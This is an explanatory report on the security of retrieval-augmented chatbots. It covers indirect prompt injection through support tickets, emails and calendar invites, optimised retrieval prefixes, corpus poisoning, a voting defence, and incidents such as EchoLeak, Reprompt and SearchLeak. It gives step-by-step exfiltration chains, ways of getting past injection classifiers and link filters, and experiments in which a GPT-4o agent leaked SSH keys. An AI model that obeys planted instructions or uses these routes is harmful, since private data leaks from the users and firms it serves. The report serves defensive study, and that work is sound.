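# Security of retrieval-augmented chatbots: prompt injection, content boundaries and conditions for release

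## What does document retrieval add to a chatbot, and what must be protected?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a chatbot's software searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Without retrieval, it can draw only on its training and on what the user types, so it cannot provide details such as a firm's travel rules or the status of a customer's order. RAG fetches that material when someone asks. Many companies use it for assistants that answer questions from staff or customers.

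Document retrieval gives anyone who can write a document in the collection some influence over the chatbot's answers, and it may expose the documents to anyone who can ask the chatbot a question. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, ranks prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

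### From document to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted to combine what a model stores in its parameters during training with a searchable index of text outside the model. Their corpus, the documents the system searches, was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into chunks, short pieces that it will index and retrieve as units. Lewis and colleagues cut every article into separate 100-word pieces, which produced 21 million chunks. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes two more careful methods. One follows a document's own headings, tables and lists, and the other splits at paragraph breaks first, then sentences, then clauses, until each piece is short enough. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in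 *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that chunk size involves a trade-off, because a large chunk can bury its central idea, while a small one can lose the sense of the passage. A chunk also lacks information that appears elsewhere in the document, so a paragraph from the ninth page will not include the word "confidential" from the first unless somebody arranges for it.

Next, a second model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that software can find similar texts by comparing numbers. The index stores these lists. When a question arrives, the system makes an embedding of the question too and looks for the chunks whose embeddings lie closest. Lewis and colleagues measured closeness with the inner product:

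score(x, z) = q(x) · d(z)

Here q(x) is the embedding of the question x and d(z) is that of the chunk z; the system multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results to get the chunk's score. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), a chunk at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.74 and a chunk at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18, so the first chunk ranks higher. Top-k retrieval then passes on the k highest-ranking chunks. Lewis and colleagues used a k of 5 or 10 in training. Many current systems combine embedding search with ordinary word search and add a reranker, another model that compares the question with the shortlisted chunks more closely before making the final selection.

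The score measures only relevance. It does not reflect who wrote the chunk, whether the chunk is true, or whether the person asking may read it. An attacker therefore has to make a document resemble the questions people will ask to get it retrieved, and a firm that wants to keep a file from some of its staff has to add its own permission check.

The last part is the prompt, the full text that the model receives. Lewis and colleagues joined the question and the retrieved passage end to end. A company assistant adds the operator's instructions, which might tell the model to answer politely, cite its sources and avoid legal matters. The model then writes an answer that mixes the retrieved text with what it learned in training, so retrieval does not confine the answer to the documents. On Natural Questions, a standard test of factual question answering, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly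 answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

The gains were large for the time. The best version answered 44.5% of the Natural Questions test correctly with a 400-million-parameter text generator, against 34.5% for an 11-billion-parameter model without retrieval. Lewis and colleagues also showed that replacing the index updates the information available to the system without retraining. This is probably the main attraction for a company, since the assistant can use a new policy as soon as somebody indexes it. It also makes the corpus worth attacking. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attacker can steer the output by changing external content, without touching the model or the prompt that the user sees.

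### Why the prompt is the weak point

The operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved chunks come from people with very different authority. The operator sets the rules, the user makes requests within them, and the author of a retrieved document should have no say in what the assistant does. These differences largely disappear in the prompt, because software converts all the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model processes them as one sequence.

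Developers try to restore the differences with role tags, which label a stretch of text as coming from the operator, the user, the model itself or an outside source. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain that the model is meant to use text under the outside-source tag to inform its answer but never follow it as a command. But the tags are tokens in the same stream, and a model treats them as significant only to the extent that it was trained to. Ye and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers moved an instruction from one role to another and often found the output unchanged. They note that the model may fail to register the role, or may register it and disregard the ranking of roles, and the operator gets the same answer either way.

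The lack of separation goes down to the model's architecture. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) attributes it to attention, the operation by which a model weighs the tokens in its input against one another: every token passes through the same operation, whatever its source. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the point into a theorem. Inside the model each token becomes a list of numbers, also called an embedding, though it is a different thing from the chunk embeddings in the search index. The word "should" gets the same list whether it stands in the operator's rules or in a stranger's email. Suppose that trusted and untrusted text are equally common and that an ideal observer must guess, from the model's internal representation alone, which kind it came from. The lowest possible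 error rate is

½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. The error reaches zero only in the second case.

This argument is stronger for some representations than for others. The starting lists of numbers certainly overlap, because instructions and documents share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not derive, a similar overlap in the richer representations deeper in the model, which take the surrounding text into account. Their conclusion rules out perfect prevention inside such a model, but it does not show how often an attack will work in practice. It also does not cover systems in which a separate program outside the model decides what the assistant may do.

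David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reaches a similar view from the practical side in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database in a form it can never interpret as a command. Prompts have no equivalent safeguard. Delimiters and plain-language warnings are still worth having, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they are not a hard security boundary.

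Prompt injection exploits this. In a direct prompt injection, a user's own message makes the model disregard the operator's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content the model later reads, such as an email or a wiki page. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it. The applicant never has access to the software, and the recruiter does not know the line is there.

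### A staff assistant with three sources

The running example is an invented firm that sells and repairs heating equipment. Its staff assistant answers employees' questions from one index built from three sources.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who may read it | What harm could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff wiki | Any employee | Any employee | A false or hostile page changes the answers that colleagues get, for instance on how to pay a supplier |
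| Support tickets | Customers and anyone else who emails the support address; support staff add notes | Support staff | An outsider plants instructions for the model; customers' addresses and complaints reach other departments |
| Personnel files | Human resources (HR) officers | HR officers | Salaries, medical notes and warnings reach colleagues |

Where a document is stored is a poor guide to how far the firm can trust it. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, contrasts content from untrusted sources, which developers must treat as hostile, with vetted corpora under access control. The personnel files fit the second description. The tickets are also stored on the firm's own servers, but they are untrusted because strangers wrote them. The wiki is harder to classify. Known employees write it, but nobody reviews their edits, and an outsider with one stolen password can edit it too.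 *SoK* also counts the indexing pipeline for a company's own documents among the components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system, and this firm's pipeline takes in strangers' tickets every day.

Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 42 describe attacks that work mainly by planting content before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers act mainly at that stage. Paper counts are a rough measure of research interest and a poor guide to how often such attacks occur, but they suggest that a firm will find more published ways of poisoning its corpus than of guarding it.

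The harms in the table concern integrity (wrong or manipulated answers) and confidentiality (answers that leak information). Xu and colleagues add availability. For example, a planted ticket could make the assistant refuse every question about a particular boiler, which would usually be a nuisance but would be more serious during a gas-safety recall.

### Three content boundaries

For the staff assistant, a content boundary means a limit on what a piece of content may do in the system. The literature has no agreed meaning for the phrase. In agent-browser's *Security*, the documentation of a tool that AI agents use to operate a web browser, content boundaries are markers around the text of a web page. Mixpeek's *What is Semantic Chunking* uses the term for the natural breaks at which software splits a document. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people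 who use companion chatbots, it means the limits users want on what the chatbot talks about.

Content boundaries are related to a better-established concept, the trust boundary, which *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) defines as an interface across which assumptions about integrity, confidentiality or authorization may fail. The paper lists seven trust boundaries, including the one between content and agent. A trust boundary is a place in a system that needs a check, and the content boundaries below are rules about what the check should enforce. The staff assistant needs three of these rules.

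The instruction boundary is the rule that the model should use retrieved text as information and never follow it as a command. Suppose someone posing as a customer opens a ticket about a faulty thermostat and adds a line telling the assistant to give an outside phone number to anyone who asks about warranties. Weeks later, an employee asks how warranty claims work. The search retrieves that ticket, the model follows the line, and the employee passes the number on to real customers. Markers like those in agent-browser, placed around retrieved text, are meant to maintain this boundary. They include a random code that a hostile page cannot predict, which makes them impractical to forge. But according to the documentation, they still depend on the model respecting them, so an attacker may not need to forge them if the model follows instructions in the text they enclose.

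The access boundary limits an answer to information from documents that the user has permission to read. Suppose a warehouse worker asks why a colleague is away. The closest match in the index is a note in the colleague's personnel file, and the answer mentions the colleague's operation. This failure can happen without an attacker or malicious text. The model worked as intended, but the search step gave it the note without checking the worker's permissions.

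The answer boundary sets which subjects, claims and details the assistant may include in an answer. It is separate from permission to read a document. Suppose an HR officer, who may open any personnel file, asks whether an employee qualifies for extra leave. The firm allows the assistant to answer yes or no and give the number of days, but forbids it to repeat diagnoses because officers paste its answers into emails to managers. If the assistant gives the diagnosis along with the number of days, it violates the answer boundary. Xu and colleagues use a similar concept, "protected knowledge", for content that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a policy allows. The answer boundary is somewhat wider because it also covers claims that come from no document, such as a view on employment law that the model supplies from its training.

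Some failures are hard to classify. Suppose an employee edits the wiki so that it gives the wrong bank account for a supplier, and the assistant repeats the number. The page contains no command, every employee is allowed to read it, and the assistant has used it only as information. Only an answer boundary that specifies which sources may support a payment detail would catch the error, and a firm that treats the problem purely as prompt injection could easily omit that rule.

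### What makes a requirement a release condition

A release condition is a stated requirement, with evidence and a pass rule, that a system must meet before people may use it. For the access boundary, the firm might require that no employee outside HR receives text from a personnel file. The evidence could come from testers who sign in as warehouse staff and ask 200 questions whose answers are only in those files, while the system logs every chunk it retrieves. The pass rule could be that a single personnel chunk in the logs blocks the launch. Checking the retrieved chunks as well as the answers makes the condition usefully stricter, because a model that receives a salary but leaves it out of one answer may well include it in the next.

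A quality score, such as the 44.5% that Lewis and colleagues reported, allows a comparison with other systems but does not determine whether anyone should use the system. Averages also hide the cases that matter most here. An assistant that answers 990 questions out of 1,000 correctly and reveals a colleague's salary in the other ten would score 99%, but a curious employee could ask those ten questions on purpose. A score can become part of a release condition once the firm sets a threshold and a consequence for missing it.

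Monitoring after launch starts too late to replace such a condition. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, because attackers will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may be noticed first. That is a good reason to monitor, but monitoring does not help with a leak that succeeds on the first ordinary question, because by then the warehouse worker knows about the operation.

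A release condition also has to allow for a decision not to release. David C writes that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution. In that case, the firm could still launch the assistant with the wiki and the tickets, and keep the personnel files out of the index.

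## How can a document change what the assistant says or does?

A stranger's support ticket can change the answer an employee of the heating firm gets weeks later, even though the stranger has no account and never uses the assistant.

### From support ticket to answer

The stranger emails the thermostat ticket, with its planted line about an outside phone number, to the support address. The ticketing software stores it like any other complaint, and the indexing pipeline adds its chunks to the index at the next run. Nothing else happens until an employee asks how warranty claims work. Because the ticket is about a thermostat under warranty, the search returns it, and the software copies it into the prompt with the genuine passages. The prompt now contains some text on the claims procedure and one sentence worded as an order. If the model follows the order, the employee reads a fluent answer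 with the wrong phone number, possibly with a citation to an internal ticket that makes it look more reliable.

The attack can fail at several points. The pipeline may split the ticket so that the complaint and the planted line fall in different chunks, and the search may then return only the complaint. Genuine chunks may match the question more closely and be retrieved instead. The model may treat the line as part of a customer's message and ignore it. The attacker cannot see which of these happened, but each attempt takes only an email, and the ticket stays in the index, where a later question may retrieve it.

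One ticket can affect many people because the search score doesn't depend on who is asking. If 40 employees ask about warranties in a month, the same chunk may enter 40 prompts. A direct prompt injection usually affects only the attacker's own conversation. Text planted in a ticket also remains after a conversation ends, and deleting the ticket doesn't help until the pipeline also removes its chunks from the index.

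So far the assistant only writes text, which can cause harm only if an employee believes it. An assistant that can also send emails or update records could itself carry out an instruction planted in a document.

### From a translation trick to planted documents

In September 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" for a trick that Riley Goodside had published the day before. Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate text that contained an instruction to ignore the request and write something else. The model followed that instruction, even when Goodside warned it in the prompt that the text might contain such directions. Within days, Twitter users were doing the same to a recruitment startup's bot that replied automatically to posts about remote work.

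Willison initially hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data, like the parameterised queries that protect databases. In an April 2023 update, he called this extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

Perez and Ribeiro studied the weakness more systematically in the same year, using text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) recounts that they distinguished two aims. The attacker may try to replace the task that the operator set, which is called goal hijacking, or to get the model to reveal the operator's instructions, which is called prompt leaking. In both cases, the attacker was the person giving the model its input.

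In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the model retrieves. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program. They showed the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in the user's browser, and found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

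The delivery routes that Greshake and colleagues list fit the staff assistant closely. An attacker can leave text where a search will find it, such as on a wiki page, or send it in, for example as a support ticket. An attacker can also trick users into delivering the text, as when an employee pastes a paragraph from a supplier's website into the chat. A short planted text can direct the model to a longer one stored elsewhere, so the part a reviewer sees may look minor. Greshake and colleagues also observed that an attacker might only have to state a goal, since the model could work out the steps, such as how to persuade a user to hand over personal details.

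These qualitative demonstrations showed that planted text could take over an application, but not how often an ordinary question would bring that text into the prompt.

### Will the search ever find the planted text?

A reasonable objection to the ticket example is that the search may not retrieve the planted instructions. The firm's index may hold hundreds of thousands of chunks, and the search passes on perhaps five. A sentence that gives orders to a language model does not look much like a question about warranty claims, so it should rank below the many chunks that do. Many earlier experiments avoided this problem, for instance by planting the instructions in the latest email and having the user ask about that email.

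Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested the objection on 11 standard collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, on subjects such as medicine, finance and fact checking. They took 100 questions from each collection, planted one malicious text per question, and checked whether it appeared among the five results. Without any preparation, the malicious text never appeared in any collection's results, so the objection is correct about attackers who don't prepare their text.

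It fails against attackers who prepare. Chang and colleagues put a short string of words in front of the malicious text, chosen by an automated search to bring its embedding closer to that of the expected question. The text enters the prompt when

sim(E(q), E(x + a)) > sₖ(q)

Here q is the question, a is the planted instruction, x is the prefix, x + a is the two joined together, and E gives the embedding of a text. The function sim is cosine similarity, the inner product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths, which ranges from −1 to 1. On the right, sₖ(q) is the similarity of the genuine chunk that ranks k-th for the question. If k is 5 and the five best genuine chunks score 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.75, the planted text only has to score above 0.75 to displace the fifth. In one of the tests, a prefix raised the similarity between planted instructions and a question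 from about −0.1 to as much as 0.76.

With a prefix of five to ten tokens, the search retrieved the planted text almost every time in seven of the 11 collections. On two harder collections, MS MARCO (web passages) and ArguAna (arguments), the rate typically passed 80% and sometimes reached 90% with about 15 tokens. An older, simpler method reached only about 20% on ArguAna.

The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, which is the right-hand side of the inequality. The number of documents made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth genuine document had an average similarity of 0.75 where the attack worked, and values went as high as 0.82 where it failed. For the heating firm, this suggests that a question about a boiler it has sold for 20 years, with dozens of close matches in the wiki and the tickets, is harder to attack than one about a model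 that came out last week, for which employees probably need the assistant most.

Eight embedding models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba Cloud, gave nearly the same result, and larger or newer models were no safer. The evidence is somewhat limited because Chang and colleagues tested the 11 collections with only one embedding model, and the eight models on only one collection of finance questions. They also tested only embedding search. Many company systems add keyword search and a reranker, which they acknowledge could weaken the attack, but they did not test this.

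### What the attacker has to know and be able to write

The attacker must be able to add one item to the corpus. For the staff assistant, anyone with an email address can do that through the ticket system. The attacker does not need to see the other documents or have access to the language model.

The attacker must also guess roughly what people will ask, because each prefix targets a particular question. An attacker can easily guess "How do warranty claims work?" but not a question about one customer's unpaid invoice. The wording does not have to match exactly. When Chang and colleagues rephrased the questions before the search, retrieval fell by less than 10 percentage points on most collections, and an attacker who prepared for several phrasings recovered the loss.

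The hardest requirement for the attacker is some knowledge of the embedding model. The attacker has to submit many trial texts to the model and read the resulting embeddings, which anyone can do with a commercial model by paying for access. In tests, this cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per target question, depending on the service. If the attacker prepares the text on the wrong model, the results vary widely. In one pairing of models, the search retrieved the text only 10% of the time, while text with prefixes prepared on the most transferable model was retrieved 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Keeping the choice of embedding model private therefore gives the firm some protection, but an attacker could try the few popular services for a few dollars.

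Two further defences at the search stage proved unreliable. One flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, since an optimised prefix often reads like a jumble of words. It caught the original attack but failed against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. The other hides random words before computing the embedding, and it had little effect even against the original attack.

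### What happens once the text is in the prompt

After a planted document is retrieved, the model must still act on its text for the attack to work. Chang and colleagues first measured this in plain question answering, with 11 open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families. One planted document told the model to answer "Yes" to everything. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, was often close to 100%. Larger models resisted the attack no better than small ones, and models with extra training in following instructions generally resisted it less, presumably because they followed the planted instructions too.

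In the more alarming experiment, the team took one user's mailbox from the Enron archive, a public collection of real emails from the collapsed American energy company, and wrote ten questions that such a user might often ask. They planted one malicious email for each question. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search the mailbox, look up contacts, send messages and run code. In 80% of trials of the most effective version, the assistant responded to a request for a summary of routine business by running a script that sent out the user's SSH keys, the credentials for logging in to other computers.

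That figure comes from a system in which several copies of the model, called agents, divided the work. When a single GPT-4o agent did everything, the same kind of attack succeeded in only 2% to 4% of trials. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that runs code in the divided system receives neither the user's question nor the malicious email, and runs a script because it appears to come from a trusted agent.

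The single agent was cautious about only some requests, however. It complied in 92% to 98% of trials when the planted email asked it to send a phishing link to everyone in the user's contacts, but in 2% to 16% when the email asked it to give a fixed answer to the user's question. The same model thus went from nearly always refusing to nearly always complying, depending on what the attacker wanted and how the developers had arranged the system, so a low compliance rate on one task is little evidence of a low rate on another.

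GPT-4o came out in 2024 and is several generations old, so these percentages should not be read as estimates for a current model, which may refuse more often. The retrieval result goes out of date more slowly because it depends on the embedding model and the other documents, which stay the same when the language model is replaced. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is also evidence from outside the laboratory that a single email can be enough.

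### Poisoning without a command

Corpus poisoning means adding documents to the corpus to change the assistant's answers. The documents may contain only false statements and no instructions. The wiki page with the wrong bank account for a supplier is an example, and the instruction boundary does not stop it.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of how this works. The search must return the false text for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads the text (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict, because a text that closely copies the question may be easy to find but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one to match the question and the other to state the false answer as fact. GPT-4 wrote the second part, taking about two attempts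 per text.

They planted five such texts for each of 100 factual questions in a collection of about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. This became the best-known number in the field, but the set-up helps to explain it. The system passed five passages to the model, and the attacker had planted five, so false text filled nearly the whole context. A more informative test varied how many of the five passages were false:

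| False passages among the five retrieved | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The percentages are attack success rates on three standard question sets. A single false passage among four genuine ones still changed about half the answers. One likely reason is that genuine passages often cover the right subject without containing the answer, so the false passage may be the only one that addresses the question directly.

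The damage is also hard to notice. Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned system 1,000 other questions. The search returned a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. A firm that tests its assistant on a general set of questions would see the usual score.

Later attacks needed fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. Chang and colleagues reached 58% on Natural Questions with a single false document and Llama 2, a 2023 model. That figure is close to the 48% in the table.

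All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be better at detecting a passage that contradicts the others, and they may also have more general knowledge. Mu and colleagues point out that a false text has to override what the model learned in training. For a public fact, such as who wrote a famous song, that training gives the model some basis for rejecting the false text. But for company facts, such as a supplier's bank account or the firm's own warranty terms, the model has only the documents to go on, so better general knowledge is unlikely to help much.

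Simple defences did poorly against false content. Rephrasing the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, because each planted text had its own wording. A filter for improbable text could not catch most of the planted passages without also flagging many genuine ones, because GPT-4 had written the planted passages fluently. The attack still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA when the model received 50 passages, only a tenth of them false. *RevPRAG* (2024) looks for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, but a firm that rents its model through an outside service usually cannot see these.

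### Answering from each passage and taking a vote

The defence with the strongest guarantee is RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. It has the model answer the question from each passage separately, then combines the answers. A passage containing false information or a planted command can corrupt the answer that comes from it, but cannot influence how the model reads the others.

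The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote, which suits questions with a fixed set of options. Planted passages push out the genuine passages at the bottom of the ranking, so the guarantee concerns the genuine ones that remain. The correct answer is certain to win if

v₁ − v₂ > m

where v₁ is the number of votes for the correct answer among the remaining genuine passages, v₂ is the number for the runner-up, and m is the number of planted passages. The attacker can at most add m votes to the runner-up.

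Suppose an employee asks how long the warranty on a boiler lasts, and the search normally returns ten passages. Seven support the right answer, five years. One is an old wiki page that gives two years, and two do not answer the question. An attacker wants the assistant to say two years:

| Planted passages | Genuine passages left | Genuine votes for five years | Genuine votes for two years | Final vote | Result |
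|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 6 to 3 | Correct |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 to 5 | Wrong |

With two planted passages, the lead among the genuine ones is 5, which is more than 2, so nothing the attacker writes can change the result. With four, the lead shrinks to 3, which is less than 4, and the attacker wins. The outdated page helps the attacker in both cases, so removing old pages from the wiki also improves security.

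Most questions to an assistant have no fixed options to choose from, so a plain vote would count "five years" and "the warranty runs for five years" as different answers. Xiang and colleagues therefore also collect keywords from each separate answer, keep those that appear often enough, and have the model write a final answer from those keywords alone. Another version combines the model's predictions for each next word.

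The test used ten passages, one of them malicious. On multiple-choice questions, the answer was provably correct for 69% to 71% of questions, whatever the attacker wrote and however well the attacker knew the defence. For short written answers, the share was 26% to 38%. These are worst-case guarantees, and the system did better against actual attacks. Planted commands and false statements succeeded in 37% to 100% of cases without the defence and in at most 15% with it. The models were small and are now old (Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B in the main tests), but the voting guarantee follows from arithmetic and does not depend on the model's age.

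The drawbacks were moderate. Answers took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long. Accuracy on short questions mostly stayed about the same, but the quality score for longer texts fell, for Mistral from 78.4 to between 63.4 and 71.2. The system also does not yet handle questions that require the model to combine several passages. For example, it cannot determine whether a customer's boiler is still under warranty if the purchase date is in one document and the terms are in another.

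A more serious problem for a company is that voting needs several genuine passages that independently contain the answer. Xiang and colleagues had web search in mind, where many sites repeat the same fact and an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. When half of the ten passages were malicious, the guarantee necessarily fell to zero. In a company's files, the correct answer may appear only once. If one wiki page gives the supplier's bank account, a single planted page produces a tie and a second one wins the vote. Planting several texts is hardly more difficult than planting one, since a stranger who can email a ticket can send several more.

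The firm could give all the tickets from outside a single shared vote. This would fit the threat better than giving each passage its own vote, though Xiang and colleagues did not test it. A stricter rule seems safer for payment details. The assistant could take account numbers only from a page that finance staff alone can edit, and say that it has no answer when the number isn't there. Employees would get fewer answers, and somebody in finance would have to keep the page up to date.

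## What has gone wrong in products already in use?

Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly shown that an outsider could take private data out of assistants sold by Microsoft and Google, often by sending one email or calendar invitation. The researchers told the vendor before publishing, and usually published after the vendor had fixed the flaw. Their reports show how the hostile text arrived, got past defences that companies were relying on, and caused data to leak, but they are much weaker evidence of how often such attacks happen.

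Most of the reports are about Microsoft 365 Copilot, a RAG assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It searches an employee's emails, chats and files in much the same way as the heating firm's assistant searches its wiki and tickets.

### EchoLeak

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack chain that the research group Aim Labs found in Copilot. In a zero-click attack, the victim does not have to open the hostile message or follow a link. The victim still has to use the assistant, because otherwise nothing would retrieve the message.

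The attack began with an email, which could be sent from any address. Microsoft runs a classifier, a model trained to recognise prompt injections, that is meant to stop them before they reach the language model. Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as if they were for the recipient and never mentioning an AI. Ordinary office emails also tell people to do things, so a filter that blocked every such message would block many legitimate ones.

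The email then had to turn up in a search. Aim Labs didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they couldn't tailor the text to it as Chang and colleagues did. They used a cruder method, which Ravia calls RAG spraying. They wrote one long email that the indexing software would cut into many chunks. Each part covered a different everyday subject, such as staff leave, and repeated the same instructions. Copilot retrieved the email when asked about various topics. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore protects a company less than the laboratory results suggested.

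Once retrieved, the instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context. That could include the conversation so far and any emails, files or chats that Copilot had fetched for the employee. Copilot's permission system worked as designed, since the employee was entitled to read all of this material. But the prompt also contained a stranger's text, and the model applied the stranger's instructions to the company's secrets. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation".

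The data still needed an outbound channel, a route out of the system. A web address can carry data because whoever runs the server it points to can read the whole address in the server's log. Microsoft had anticipated this and filtered external links out of Copilot's answers, but the filter missed some other ways of writing a link. Aim Labs then replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads without a click.

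The Copilot page also had a content security policy, which limits the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but several Microsoft services were, including a Teams service that would fetch any address on request. The attack therefore sent the browser's request through Teams to the attacker's server. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation from the attacker.

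Copilot normally lists the sources of an answer, and seeing the email there might have alerted the employee. But the email contained an instruction that its "recipient" never refer to it, and Copilot left it off the list.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft completed the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knows, customers' administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

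### The Gemini calendar flaw

A leak does not require a web address. In January 2026, The Hacker News, a security news site, reported a flaw that the firm Miggo Security had found in Google's Gemini assistant. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions took effect only when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether there were any meetings on Tuesday.

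Gemini then read the invitation along with the rest of the calendar. It summarised the user's private meetings for the day, wrote the summary into the description of a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless reply. In many company set-ups the attacker could see the new event. Google Calendar's privacy controls did not prevent this, because Gemini was using the user's own access.

A filter for external links would not have stopped this leak, because the data left through a normal calendar feature. The heating firm would create a similar route for stealing data if it let its assistant post replies to support tickets. A customer could plant instructions in a ticket and then read the stolen text in the reply.

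Google has since fixed the flaw. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* describes an earlier one, which Google had already fixed, in which researchers put instructions in an event's title. That attack could extract emails and operate smart-home devices.

### Reprompt and SearchLeak

In two further cases, the hostile text arrived in a link. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes how the security company Varonis attacked Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot. A link to Copilot can contain a question, which Copilot runs as soon as the page opens. If a victim clicks a link containing the attacker's question, Copilot runs it as though the victim had typed it. The link looks safe because it leads to a genuine Microsoft site.

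Copilot had a safeguard that removed private data from web requests, but it covered only the first request. Varonis got around it by telling Copilot to do everything twice. The attacker's server could then reply with new instructions, asking for the user's location, recent files or past conversations one step at a time, even after the user had closed the chat. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed what data the attacker wanted.

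Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. It did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot (The Hacker News, *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot*, 2026), so a company's security team could reasonably have disregarded the report.

Five months later, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) showed that the same kind of link worked against the search page of the enterprise product. This surprised Varonis's researchers, who had expected the enterprise guardrails to stop it. The weakness at the start of the Reprompt chain affected enterprise customers too, although Reprompt's safeguard bypass and exchange with the attacker's server did not.

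The attacker could also reach more valuable data. After one click, Copilot searched the employee's mailbox, calendar and shared files, where it could find login codes, meeting notes or salary information. It put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's software was supposed to make such images harmless by turning them into plain text, but it did this only when the answer was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it was being written, had already requested the image. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address, as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

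Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) by the time Varonis published its advisory on 15 June 2026, and customers did not have to do anything. Taler reports that Microsoft rated the flaw "critical", its top severity rating. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* gives Microsoft's numerical score as 6.5, because the victim had to click, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 after judging that no interaction was necessary. A company that patches or investigates only flaws above a certain score could have handled this one differently depending on which score it used.

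### ReLeak

Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs after the network security company Cato Networks bought its parent firm in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the team published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), a sequel to EchoLeak that presents three more zero-click attack chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

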